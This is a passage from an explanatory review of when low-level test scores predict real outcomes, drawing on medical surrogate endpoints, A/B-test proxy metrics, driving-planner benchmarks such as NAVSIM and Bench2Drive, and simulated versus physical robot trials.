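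*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. In engineering terms, a better test score must go with a better chance of mission success, the change must not lower scores anywhere in their range, and at any given score the changed system must do at least as well in missions as the old one. A tester can check only the second condition with low-level tests. The power-hungry classifier violates the third, which a tester can confirm only with mission results or a very good understanding of everything else the change affects.

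### Prentice's criteria and evidence from many trials

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal standard in 1989. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) explains that he wanted a test for any effect on the surrogate to also be a valid test for an effect on the true outcome. This requires the surrogate to predict the outcome and to capture the whole effect of the treatment. Once a doctor knows a patient's surrogate value, the treatment the patient received should give no further information about the outcome. A treatment effect on the surrogate must also lead to an effect on the average risk.

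For a classifier, Prentice's main criterion means that two versions with the same test score must have the same chance of mission success. One important difference that the test doesn't measure, such as speed or power use, is enough to violate it. The criterion is also hard to confirm, because a small study may have too little data to detect a remaining difference in mission success between the versions. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning trials, calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

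Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a more practical approach in 2000, using many trials instead of one. They ask separately whether patients with better markers have better outcomes, and whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. To answer the second question, researchers plot one point for each trial, with the treatment's effect on the marker on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. They calculate $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcome effects that the marker effects account for. If five programmes raised their classifier scores by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points and mission success rose by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points respectively, $R^2$ would be 1.

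The two questions can have very different answers. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes an analysis of 12 breast-cancer trials with 11,955 patients who received drugs before surgery. Patients with no detectable cancer left after the drugs later had relapses and other serious events at 44% of the rate of the other patients. But across the trials, a drug's effect on this marker gave almost no information about its effect on those later events ($R^2 = 0.03$).

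One explanation is that patients with less dangerous tumours tend to do well on both measures whatever drug they receive. Another is that doctors give stronger treatment to patients whose marker is bad, much as engineers repair a system that fails a test, which weakens the link between the marker and the outcome. The estimate is uncertain because there were only 12 trials and they compared quite different treatments, but the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is still only 0.25.

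Markers can also pass validation. In eight trials of treatment after surgery for one type of breast cancer, time without disease predicted the effect on survival with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Buyse and colleagues estimate that using this marker could halve the time needed to get a trial's result.

A validated marker may later stop predicting outcomes. In advanced bowel cancer, the time before the disease got worse had an $R^2$ of 0.98 for survival across ten trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that the spread of effective follow-up treatments may weaken such links, because a patient whose first treatment fails can now do well on the next one. The same could happen in a satellite network. If a software update helped operators recover lost ships, a better classifier would improve missions less than before, and the old validation would no longer apply.

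The required strength of the association is partly a matter of convention. Weir and Taylor report that Germany's health technology agency counts a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for $R^2$ is at least 0.72. The first bowel-cancer result meets this threshold, with a lower end of 0.88. The breast-cancer marker with an $R^2$ of 0.85 does not, because the lower end of its interval is 0.67. Another approach is to calculate the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the marker that would justify predicting any improvement in the outcome. For a classifier, this might show that a gain of ten points almost certainly helps missions, while a gain of two points is too small to predict any benefit.

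Weir and Taylor also describe a ranking of evidence that engineers could adopt unchanged. The weakest level is a plausible mechanism, such as the argument that a network can't track ships it doesn't detect. The middle level is an observed association, for example that networks with better classifiers succeed more often. The strongest level requires randomised trials in which changes that improve the marker also improve the outcome. These trials should test the same kind of treatment, so evidence from retraining a classifier would not validate the same score for judging a new camera. A correlation between component scores and mission success across existing systems reaches only the middle level. It may be enough for ranking those systems, but it does not show that raising the score will raise mission success.

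Medicine often does not meet its own standard for validating surrogates. In a review that Weir and Taylor cite, 61% of US cancer-drug approvals based on surrogates relied on one with no documented correlation with mortality.

### Proxy metrics in online experiments

Internet companies have records of hundreds of A/B tests, in which they randomly give some users the old version of a product and others a version with a changed design. The outcome a company cares about, such as whether people keep using the product, changes slowly and is noisy, so analysts use faster measures, called proxy metrics, such as clicks.

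Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, used 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system to work out which proxies to trust. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in an experiment and the true effect on the long-term outcome. It equals

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + N/V}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome, $N$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $V$ is the variance of the true effects on the proxy.

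The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose one proxy has an $r$ of 0.9 and an $N/V$ of 8, while a less noisy one has an $r$ of 0.6 and an $N/V$ of 0.44. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.50, so the less relevant proxy is better. With ten times as many users, the noise variance falls to a tenth and the qualities become 0.67 and 0.59, so the more relevant proxy is better. Similarly, a tester with few trials may do better with a component score than with a more realistic but noisier test of the whole system.

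The trade-off between relevance and sensitivity seems common. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) also reports that the more sensitive a proxy is in the short term, the less well it detects changes in the long-term outcome.

The best combination of metrics that Tripuraneni and colleagues found had a quality of 0.30 on held-out experiments. If true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, as they assume, a proxy of that quality points in the right direction about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Many of the errors would be on changes with tiny effects, where the direction hardly matters. The proxy is still a weak guide to any single change, even though the company had far more data than most engineering programmes. The risk of the paradox also depends on the average size of the effects. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that a strong correlation leaves some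 risk when effects are small, while a weak one can be safe if treatments usually improve both marker and outcome a lot.

Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. Analysts measure the proxy and the outcome on the same users, so a chance difference between the groups being compared affects both measurements. In a synthetic example from Tripuraneni and colleagues, the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2, but noise raises the correlation in the raw data to about 0.53. The same could happen to a tester who takes classifier scores and mission results from the same exercises, since a calm day at sea would improve both. Taking the two measurements from separate runs avoids the problem.

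*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes using past experiments to count how often each metric gives a false alarm, misses a real effect, or gets the effect's direction wrong. Direction errors matter most for design changes, because a team that acts on one will make its product worse.

More data on the proxy doesn't remove these errors. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) simulates a team that launches a change whenever the proxy shows a significant improvement. Among changes with no effect on the real outcome, the share launched by mistake rose as the experiments grew, because larger experiments detected smaller improvements in the proxy that were real but irrelevant. A tester who runs a million classifier tests can likewise be sure that the classifier has improved without knowing whether missions will.

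Chou recommends combining the proxy with the real outcome and giving the outcome more weight as the experiment grows. In data from 15 Netflix experiments, the proxy was clicks and the outcome the company cared about more was plays. The best weight on clicks was 52% with 5 million users in each group and about 10% with 25 million, with the rest on plays. Mission results should likewise be combined with component scores, even when there are few of them, and should get more weight as they accumulate.

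### Where the analogy with engineered systems fails

These methods need many comparable changes with known outcomes, and few engineering programmes have them. The breast-cancer analysis was controversial because it included only 12 trials. A defence programme may test only one or two major changes in full missions, and it rarely assigns the old and new versions to missions at random.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also assume that past and future experiments come from the same population, which they found reasonable for one company's recommendation system. Satellites, driving software and language-model agents differ from one another much more than that system's experiments do, and a new design may fail in ways no earlier design did. Similarly, in medicine, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied the CAST result too broadly, to heart conditions the trial never covered.

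A drug also stays the same after its trial, while engineers keep changing an AI system. They can even train it on the test used as the marker, or on very similar data. The score may then rise because the system has learned the test's peculiarities, and the score can stop predicting mission success even if it did so for every earlier version.

In other ways engineers are better off than doctors. A tester can run two versions of a system through the same simulated mission and compare the outcomes directly, whereas a doctor can't give one patient both the drug and the placebo from the same starting point. Engineers can also plant a fault in one component and trace its effects through the rest of the system, which could reveal a harmful side effect before any mission. Both methods depend on the simulation or test rig reproducing whatever makes real missions fail.

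## Experiments on driving software: recorded data against simulated driving

Researchers can run many versions of driving software in a simulator, so they have compared simpler tests of it with more complete ones. Most of these experiments concern the planner, the program that chooses where the car should go over the next few seconds. In open-loop evaluation, testers run the planner on recordings of human driving and score its plans, but the plans don't affect the input it receives next. In closed-loop evaluation, the planner drives, usually in a simulator, and each action changes its next input. Open-loop evaluation is the low-level test here. Closed-loop simulation is closer to the mission, though not as close as a real journey on a public road.

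### How a planner can match human drivers and still drive badly

A common open-loop score is displacement error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's. This average does not show whether errors accumulate. Suppose two planners each have an average heading error of 1°. One errs alternately to the left and right, so its car wobbles slightly around the middle of the lane. The other always errs to the left, and at 30 km/h its car is a metre off course after about seven seconds. The two score equally well on recordings, because every new image comes from a car that a human kept in the lane.

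When a car drifts, its planner also receives unfamiliar views. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) calls this the distribution shift problem. If the human drivers in the training data always stayed near the centre of the lane, a planner trained to imitate them had no examples of how to return there, so a small error can lead to a larger one.

Another problem is that other road users in a recording keep to their original paths whatever the planner does. A planner that cuts in just ahead of another car may therefore score well, even though a real driver might brake or swerve and cause a crash.

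Timid driving lowers scores only slightly in tests on recorded data, because each test lasts a few seconds. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, describe how the penalty could grow on a longer route. A car that drives slightly too slowly misses a green light, waits through the red one, falls behind schedule and runs out of time. A very cautious planner may also never find a gap in traffic that it rates as safe.

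Open-loop scores can also be too harsh. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that they often penalise valid alternatives. If the human driver waited behind a parked van and the planner would have gone around it, the planner gets a large displacement error even if both choices were safe.

### Early experiments with steering and displacement errors

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 neural networks to steer a car from camera images, varying their training data, depth and other settings. Each network then attempted 25 trips in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, in a town and weather absent from its training data. Among the half of the networks with the smallest errors, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 (ignoring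 the sign, since larger errors should mean fewer completed trips).

Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of them. The one that always crashed typically did so because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. These mistakes are brief, so they barely change the prediction error averaged over hours of driving.

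Better error measures and better recordings both strengthened the relationship between error on recorded data and success in simulated driving. Absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight than squared error does, had a correlation of 0.61 with success. Counting how often the network chose wrongly between left, right and straight on gave 0.65. Codevilla and colleagues also added up errors over several steps to capture drift, and were surprised that this did no better than absolute error. Keeping squared error but adding images from two side-facing cameras gave the largest gain, raising the correlation to 0.77. These images resemble the view from a car that is no longer pointing along the road.

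They also checked whether a developer could use the scores to choose the best design. In 12 comparisons, each among two to four versions of a network, the version with the lowest squared error was the best driver six times, while a random choice would be right about five times. A score that counts how often the steering error exceeds a tenth of the correct angle identified the best driver ten times.

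According to Wang and colleagues, Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that displacement error had no meaningful correlation with closed-loop driving quality. In that year's nuPlan Challenge, a planning competition, the planner with the best open-loop results drove poorly in closed loop.

Part of the problem is that many recordings are easy. About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes, a popular set of recordings, show simple straight driving, according to *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a planner of the same name. AD-MLP, a planner that uses no sensor data about the road, gets excellent scores on nuScenes. But on recordings of more difficult situations, it had the largest displacement error of all the planners in the paper's comparison, and in closed loop it completed no routes successfully.

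*DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners in simulated copies of real traffic. AD-MLP was again the worst on both kinds of test. VAD had the lowest displacement error, but UniAD performed best in simulation, with a success rate of 47%. Displacement error on difficult recordings may therefore be enough to reject a very poor planner, but not to choose the best one.

### The NAVSIM score and Bench2Drive

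NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, scores safety and progress instead of displacement. The planner sees a moment from a real drive and plans the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along the planned path while other road users follow the recording. The score for each scene is

$$N \times D \times \frac{5T + 2C + 5P}{12}$$

where $N$ stands for avoiding collisions, $D$ for staying on the road, $T$ for never coming within a second of a collision, $C$ for comfort and $P$ for progress along the route. Because $N$ and $D$ multiply everything else, a plan that causes a crash with another road user scores zero. The test is still open-loop, since the planner never has to deal with the consequences of its plan.

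Bench2Drive, also from 2024, is a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA. The routes cover 44 kinds of situation, and the other road users react to the car. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, reduced for each violation. For example, a car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle once scores 60.

Wang and colleagues searched the published results of 15 planners and found eight with complete results on both benchmarks.

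| Planner | NAVSIM score | Collision avoidance ($N$) | Progress ($P$) | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
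| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the driving score is 0.90. Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress has the highest rank correlation with the driving score, at 0.83. The correlation is 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for collision avoidance.

Displacement error was a much worse predictor of driving score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of -0.36 between the two across seven planners (a perfect error measure would have -1), but the figures in their table give -0.14. Both correlations are too weak to be useful. The negative sign also depends on one planner, TCP, which had by far the largest error and the worst driving score. Among the other six, larger errors went with slightly better driving.

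### Why SafeDrive fell from third to fifth

SafeDrive came third on NAVSIM but fifth in simulated driving. On NAVSIM, it had the best results for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping its distance. Putting its average results into the formula gives $0.995 \times 0.990 \times 0.923 = 0.909$, or 90.9 out of 100. Its official score is 91.6 because NAVSIM applies the formula to each scene before averaging. On Bench2Drive, SafeDrive completed 42% of routes without a violation, while VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which had lower NAVSIM scores, each completed about 50%.

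Wang and colleagues attribute this to timid driving, which they say led to penalties for slowness and for running out of time. This explanation fits their own data poorly. By their account, the rules used for the eight driving scores do not penalize slow driving, and they relax the time limit. SafeDrive also made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt did.

Chance may be part of the explanation. The driving scores typically come from a single run, and Wang and colleagues put the run-to-run variance at about 5 points. SafeDrive and VADv2 differ by 9.4 points. If the 5-point figure is a standard deviation, single runs of two equally good planners would differ by at least that much nearly one time in five.

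Changing the weights in the formula would not help. SafeDrive drove worse than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt but beats both on every part of the NAVSIM score except comfort, where all eight planners are nearly perfect. Any formula that rewards better results on the other parts will therefore rank it above them. DriveSuprim also drove worse than SparseDriveV2 but beats it on every part. These are the only three pairs in the wrong order, so 0.90 is the highest rank correlation that any such formula could reach on these data.

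The mistakes would lower the driving score moderately. A buyer who chose SafeDrive over VADv2 because of its NAVSIM score would get a driving score 9.4 points lower. The mean maximum rank violation over all eight planners is 4.8 points, about the same as the run-to-run variance.

### What eight planners can show

A correlation from eight planners is very uncertain. The simple Fisher approximation gives a 95% interval of

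$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.905) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{8-3}}\right)$$

or 0.55 to 0.98. The interval for progress is 0.31 to 0.97, and the one for collision avoidance is -0.37 to 0.88. The data are therefore too thin to establish that progress is the better predictor. Leaving out SafeDrive alone would raise the figure for collision avoidance from 0.45 to 0.67. All eight planners also scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collision avoidance, which leaves little room for differences between them to show up in driving.

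The 0.90 correlation also depends heavily on the weaker planners. Among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is 0.60. A newer version of NAVSIM adds traffic lights and lane keeping, and the tables of Wang and colleagues include five planners with results for it. The rank correlation between those results and simulated driving is 0.40. Five planners are too few for either figure to be reliable, but a buyer choosing among the best planners has little evidence that NAVSIM would help.

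Wang and colleagues proposed a shorter formula, $N \times D \times P$, after seeing how each part correlated with driving. It ranks the eight planners in the same order as the full formula, so its rank correlation is also 0.90. But they chose and evaluated it on the same planners, which can make a formula look better than it is. With eight planners, a score unrelated to driving has a 5% chance of reaching a rank correlation of about 0.64 or more. With 20 such scores, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one reaches it is over 60%. A correlation of 0.90 is unlikely to be pure luck of this kind, but the short formula might do worse than the full one on new planners. Wang and colleagues say that it needs checking again as more results appear.

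A planner's two results may come from different trained networks. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained iPad on NAVSIM's recordings for one benchmark and on Bench2Drive's recordings for the other. A high correlation between the benchmarks could then mean that good designs do well on both, without showing that a particular network's score on recordings predicts how it will drive.

Both tests are simulations. NAVSIM uses real pictures, but a computer carries out the plan. In Bench2Drive, the streets, the pictures and the other drivers are artificial. The correlation of 0.90 does not show that either test predicts driving on public roads.

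The closed-loop results depend on the scoring rules. VAD beats UniAD by 39.4 to 37.7 when the driving score includes penalties for slow driving, but UniAD beats VAD by 45.8 to 42.4 without them. A developer would have to decide how much slowness matters before asking which low-level test predicts good driving.

### A larger comparison

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, compared open-loop and closed-loop results for 83 planners. They also added a second stage to NAVSIM to test whether planners can recover from their own errors. The planner first plans four seconds ahead from a real image, then plans again from artificial images that show the same road from various positions around where the human driver ended up. Positions closest to the end of the planner's own path count most towards the score. Because the researchers make the images in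 advance, each scene requires only about 13 plans, compared with 80 for eight seconds of closed-loop simulation.

The two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results in the nuPlan simulator, compared with 0.83 for the one-stage score. Testing recovery thus seems to help, much as the side-facing cameras did for Codevilla and colleagues. The two-stage correlation was still above 0.85 with a quarter of the artificial images. Displacement error had almost no correlation with the closed-loop results.

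These figures are more precise than those from eight planners, but probably too high. The 83 planners were variants of only five basic designs, and some just continued the car's current motion. Any reasonable test would rank these planners low, which raises the correlation. All 83 received the true positions of surrounding objects, so the comparison excludes perception errors. Cao and colleagues also chose how to weight and combine the two stages after comparing how well several methods correlated with the closed-loop results. They do not claim any correlation with real driving.

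### Different versions of one design

A developer often has to choose between versions of the same planner. Guo and colleagues studied this case with 20 checkpoints, copies of a network saved at different points in its training. They scored each checkpoint on Bench2Drive's recordings with a formula like NAVSIM's, then had it drive in closed-loop simulation. Checkpoints with better overall or progress scores tended to drive better, but those with better scores for collisions and time to collision tended to drive worse.

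A developer who picked the checkpoint with the fewest collisions on recordings would therefore tend to pick one that drives badly. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because the road users in recordings don't react. Comfort also correlated negatively with driving performance, probably because many Bench2Drive routes require sudden braking. Guo and colleagues took the checkpoints from late in training, when the network had stabilised, so the differences between the checkpoints may have been small and partly due to chance.

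Engineers at Waymo, a driverless-car company, found a much more consistent relationship. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), they trained models that shared a basic design but differed in size and amount of computation. Each model then drove through 30-second simulated scenarios in which some of the other road users reacted. As computation increased, both the open-loop errors and the number of failed scenarios fell steadily. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly reports that planners trained to imitate human drivers improved on both kinds of test when they had more training data.

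Waymo's way of measuring failure probably strengthened the relationship between open-loop and closed-loop results. A model failed a scenario if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The closed-loop test therefore partly measured imitation, which the open-loop test also measured. The engineers also adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, which removed one of the main reasons the two kinds of results differ.

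The Waymo models spanned a more than hundredfold range of computation, whereas Guo and colleagues compared copies of one nearly finished network. Open-loop scores may reveal large improvements within a design but not small ones. The Waymo result doesn't show that every way of reducing open-loop error improves driving, because the engineers varied only scale, which could improve open-loop error and driving separately. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo for the claim that the relationship between the two does not hold across designs, but Waymo's closed-loop experiment covered a single design. The evidence for that claim comes from other studies.

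### From component errors to driving failures

Planners depend on other components, such as the detector that locates nearby vehicles and people. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested 16 detectors, one at a time, in the same driving system on 36 routes in CARLA. Average precision, the standard measure of detection, had a correlation of 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. The nuScenes Detection Score, which also accounts for errors in size, direction and speed, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.91.

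Giving nearby objects more weight raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. The best component test may therefore depend on which failure the tester wants to predict. Schreier and colleagues also measured how much detection errors changed the planner's output. This measure seems closer to the system's purpose, but its correlation with driving was lower, at 0.70 to 0.78.

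These correlations are high for a component test, but the set-up favoured high correlations. Only the detector changed, and the system received perfect information about its lane and the traffic lights, so bad driving had few causes other than detection errors. The researchers also calculated the detection and driving scores from the same drives, so an unusually easy drive would have improved both. The correlations would probably be lower for detectors tested on separate recordings and installed in cars with different planners.

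Cao and colleagues found that perception and planning scores can also change independently. When they gave one planner artificial copies of real pictures, its score for recognising roads, pavements and vehicles fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. When they used pictures from the altered positions in the second stage, the perception score fell only to 36.9, but the planning score fell to 44.2. The unfamiliar positions apparently hurt planning and the lost detail didn't, although the later scenes may also have been harder.

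*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) examined individual failures instead of correlations. It tested three steering networks in 90 simulated scenarios each. A network failed the open-loop test if its average steering error was at least 2.5°, and failed the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. These limits correspond because a car travelling at 30 km/h with its heading off by 2.5° is about a metre off course after 2.7 seconds. The results across all three networks were as follows.

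| Open-loop result | Unsafe in closed loop | Safe in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 74 | 2 |
| Pass | 150 | 44 |

Of the 76 open-loop failures, 97% led to unsafe driving, which strongly supports the warning claim. The two exceptions were close to the limits, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the road had been too short for the car to drift further. The assurance claim was poorly supported, because 77% of the passes also led to unsafe driving. In one such case, the steering error stayed below 1°, but the errors accumulated and the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane.

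The 97% is high partly because these networks drove unsafely in 83% of all the tests. The open-loop test caught 33% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones. If those rates held for a better system that drove unsafely in only 10% of scenarios, 46% of the flagged scenarios would be unsafe, as would 7% of those that passed.

Ul Haq and colleagues then looked for conditions in which testers could rely on the open-loop result and skip the simulation. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no condition that predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy. The conditions also differed between networks, so a rule learned on one would have been little help with another.

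In a later replication, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella found closer agreement, both in simulation and with a radio-controlled model car. The network's failures were consistent with the car's failures, provided that testers used accurate labels and similar-looking images and examined the place just before the car failed. This suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from the method of comparison. However, testers know where the car failed only after it has driven, so the finding is more useful for explaining failures than for forecasting them.

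Testers can also build component tests from complete drives. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages that the parts of a driving system exchanged during simulated drives, then fed the same inputs to the planner alone. The planner tests detected all 658 collisions from the full simulations and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. Unlike ordinary recordings, these inputs include situations created by the system's own errors. Engineers can use them to check quickly whether a repair has changed the planner's response to a known failure, but they must first find that failure by running the full simulation.

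## Experiments on robots: simulated trials against physical trials

The driving experiments mostly compared one computer test with another. Robot researchers can more easily add a physical trial, because an arm on a table can fail without endangering anyone. In the paired design, researchers run the same policies on the same tasks in a simulator and on a real robot. A policy is the trained program that turns camera images, and usually a written instruction, into movements. The researchers then check whether each policy's simulated success rate matches its physical one, or at least whether both sets of rates put the policies in the same order.

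A simulated trial of a short task can differ from the mission in realism and in scale. The gap in realism is the difference between the simulated and physical versions of the same task, such as putting a cup on a plate. The gap in scale is the difference between one short task like this and a mission made up of many, such as clearing up a whole kitchen. The paired design measures the gap in realism.

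Kadian and colleagues published an early study of this kind in 2020. According to *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, such work showed that good simulated performance doesn't guarantee good physical performance, and that researchers should check a simulator against physical trials instead of trusting it because it looks realistic. SIMPLER, a 2024 project, applied this idea to robot arms running policies trained on real data. It identified differences in appearance and in how the arm responds to commands as the main obstacles to agreement between simulated and physical results. Later studies adopted its measure of serious ranking mistakes, the mean maximum rank violation.

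### Correct rankings with wrong success rates

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldComposer*, built simulated rooms from panoramic photographs. They compared four kinds of policy on three tasks, each under four conditions: a familiar scene and object, a new scene, a new object, and both new. They ran 100 simulated and 20 physical trials for every combination. Averaged over the tasks, the results gave 16 pairs of simulated and physical success rates, with a correlation of 0.91.

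These data support the ranking claim well. Under each of the four conditions, the simulated averages put the policies in the same order as the physical averages, apart from one tie. The simulated success rates are much less accurate, as the averages for each task show.

| Task | Simulated success | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out tableware | 56% | 58% |
| Opening a microwave | 59% | 71% |
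| Folding cloth | 47% | 28% |

Simulated success rates were too low for the microwave and too high for the cloth, so averaging over tasks cancels much of the error. Across the 48 individual results in Lu and colleagues' tables, simulated and physical success rates have a correlation of 0.80 and differ by an average of 17 percentage points. Some of that difference is due to chance, because 20 physical trials give only a rough estimate. But all 16 simulated rates for cloth were too high. One policy folded a new garment in a new scene 38% of the time in simulation and 5% of the time on the robot.

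The study also appears to depart from the paired design. Lu and colleagues describe training on 100 demonstrations per task for the simulated tests and 50 human demonstrations per task for the physical ones. The correlation may therefore compare two trained versions of each design, as some of the driving comparisons did.

In *DREAM* (2026), Sato, Matsushima and colleagues rebuilt a robot's workspace in simulation from a short video and tested three policies on two tasks, with 15 trials per policy on each task. The tasks were putting a block into a bowl and putting a banana and then a peach onto a plate. The correlations between simulated and physical results were 0.98 and 0.99, with no ranking errors. However, each correlation rests on only three policies. Three unrelated pairs of results would reach 0.98 about 6% of the time, and a random ordering of three policies would be right one time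 in six.

Simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points below the physical rates for five of the six combinations of policy and task, and about right for the sixth. One success more or less in 15 trials changes a rate by 6.7 points, so any one of these gaps could be due to chance. But no simulated rate was too high, which suggests a real bias. A tester could correct a steady bias by adding about ten points to every simulated rate. This would not work for WorldComposer, where a correction based on the microwave results would make the forecasts for cloth worse.

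Simulators can also give scores that are too high overall. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), Wang, Syed and colleagues trained a video model to predict what the camera will see after each movement, and used it as the simulator. They tested four kinds of policy on four tasks, from 20 starting positions per task. Simulated and physical scores had a strong positive correlation, but the simulated scores tended to be slightly too high on three of the tasks.

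Two of the researchers' choices probably raised the correlation. They included half-trained copies of the policies, and a wide spread from weak to strong policies raises the correlation, as it did for the driving planners. They also drew the starting positions from the same range of situations they had used to train the simulator, so the result doesn't show how the simulator would perform in unfamiliar ones.

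### How much depends on the simulator

The *Practical Recipe* study compared three simulators using the same five policies and up to nine tabletop tasks. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording or the objects, and ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 physical trials. The average rank correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

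A lower correlation did not always mean a worse choice of policy. VLA-Arena and REALM both ranked the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ first under all four kinds of change. On the real robot, it came first under three and second under the fourth. A buyer who wanted only the best policy would have made the same choice with either simulator.

The physical ranking is uncertain because each policy had about 45 physical trials for each kind of change. If two policies both truly succeed half the time, their measured success rates would differ by ten percentage points or more in about a third of such comparisons. Even a perfect simulator would therefore often produce a different ranking from the physical trials.

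The researchers also checked whether the same changes hurt performance in simulation and on the real robot. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance the most, followed by a changed layout. REALM reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, the changed layout hurt performance by far the most, so a team that relied on VLA-Arena might have worked on the wrong weakness. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects.

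A little extra training in REALM raised the average rank correlation between its results and the physical trials from 0.70 to 0.875. The training gets a policy used to the simulator's artificial images, so its failures there are more likely to reflect weaknesses it also has on the robot. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the policies seemed to adapt too closely to the simulator, and the simulated trials no longer correctly showed which changes did the most harm. But the researchers chose both the simulator and the amount of training by comparing results with these same physical trials, so the agreement may be lower for new policies or tasks.

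Ranawaka and colleagues ran the same policies in their own simulator, SimFoundry, and in a rival, PolaRiS. SimFoundry's results had an average correlation of 0.911 with physical trials, and the average for PolaRiS was more than 0.59 lower. PolaRiS does better after extra training like that in REALM, but the comparison left that training out. Still, two simulators built to copy real scenes gave very different results for the same policies, so a high correlation for one simulator is no evidence that another simulator's will be high.

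The SimFoundry figure also depends on how the researchers matched policies to tasks. They tested five general-purpose policies on four easier tasks, and three policies with task-specific training on three harder ones, so that the scores would not all be zero. This is reasonable, because policies that all fail a task can't be ranked on it. But the correlation for each harder task therefore comes from at most three policies.

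### A weaker result, and conditions outside the test

Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, compared simulated scores with published results from real robots. They ran five trained policies through 3,876 trials in SimplerEnv, the SIMPLER software. Each policy got one score from the standard starting positions and another from trials in which an object had been moved to a new position. They kept only the new positions where a separate reference policy usually succeeded. Both sets of scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.60 with the physical success rates.

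Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Five policies make ten pairs, so a tau of 0.60 means that eight pairs were in the right order and two were in the wrong order. Tau is not directly comparable with the correlations above 0.9. With five policies and no ties, a tau of 0.60 corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of 0.7 or 0.8, about the same as REALM's. The mean maximum rank violations were 0.064 and 0.056, or about six points.

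The thousands of simulated trials make each policy's simulated score more precise, but there are only five policies to rank. That is too few to show whether moving the objects made the simulator a better or worse guide to the physical results.

The main experiments of Ide and colleagues show a problem that a paired comparison can miss. They used LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. In six of the ten tasks in one part of LIBERO, the object the robot must pick up is in the same place in all 50 standard trials. Two policies, X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, each succeeded in about 98% of the standard trials. When the researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres, again to places where a reference policy usually succeeded, X-VLA's success rate fell to 22% and $\pi_{0.5}$'s to 90%.

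If a paired study used only the standard positions, the simulated and physical results could agree perfectly without revealing this difference. A high correlation applies only to the conditions tested, and rare conditions are the easiest to leave out. With five physical trials per task, a situation that comes up once in 100 missions will probably not appear.

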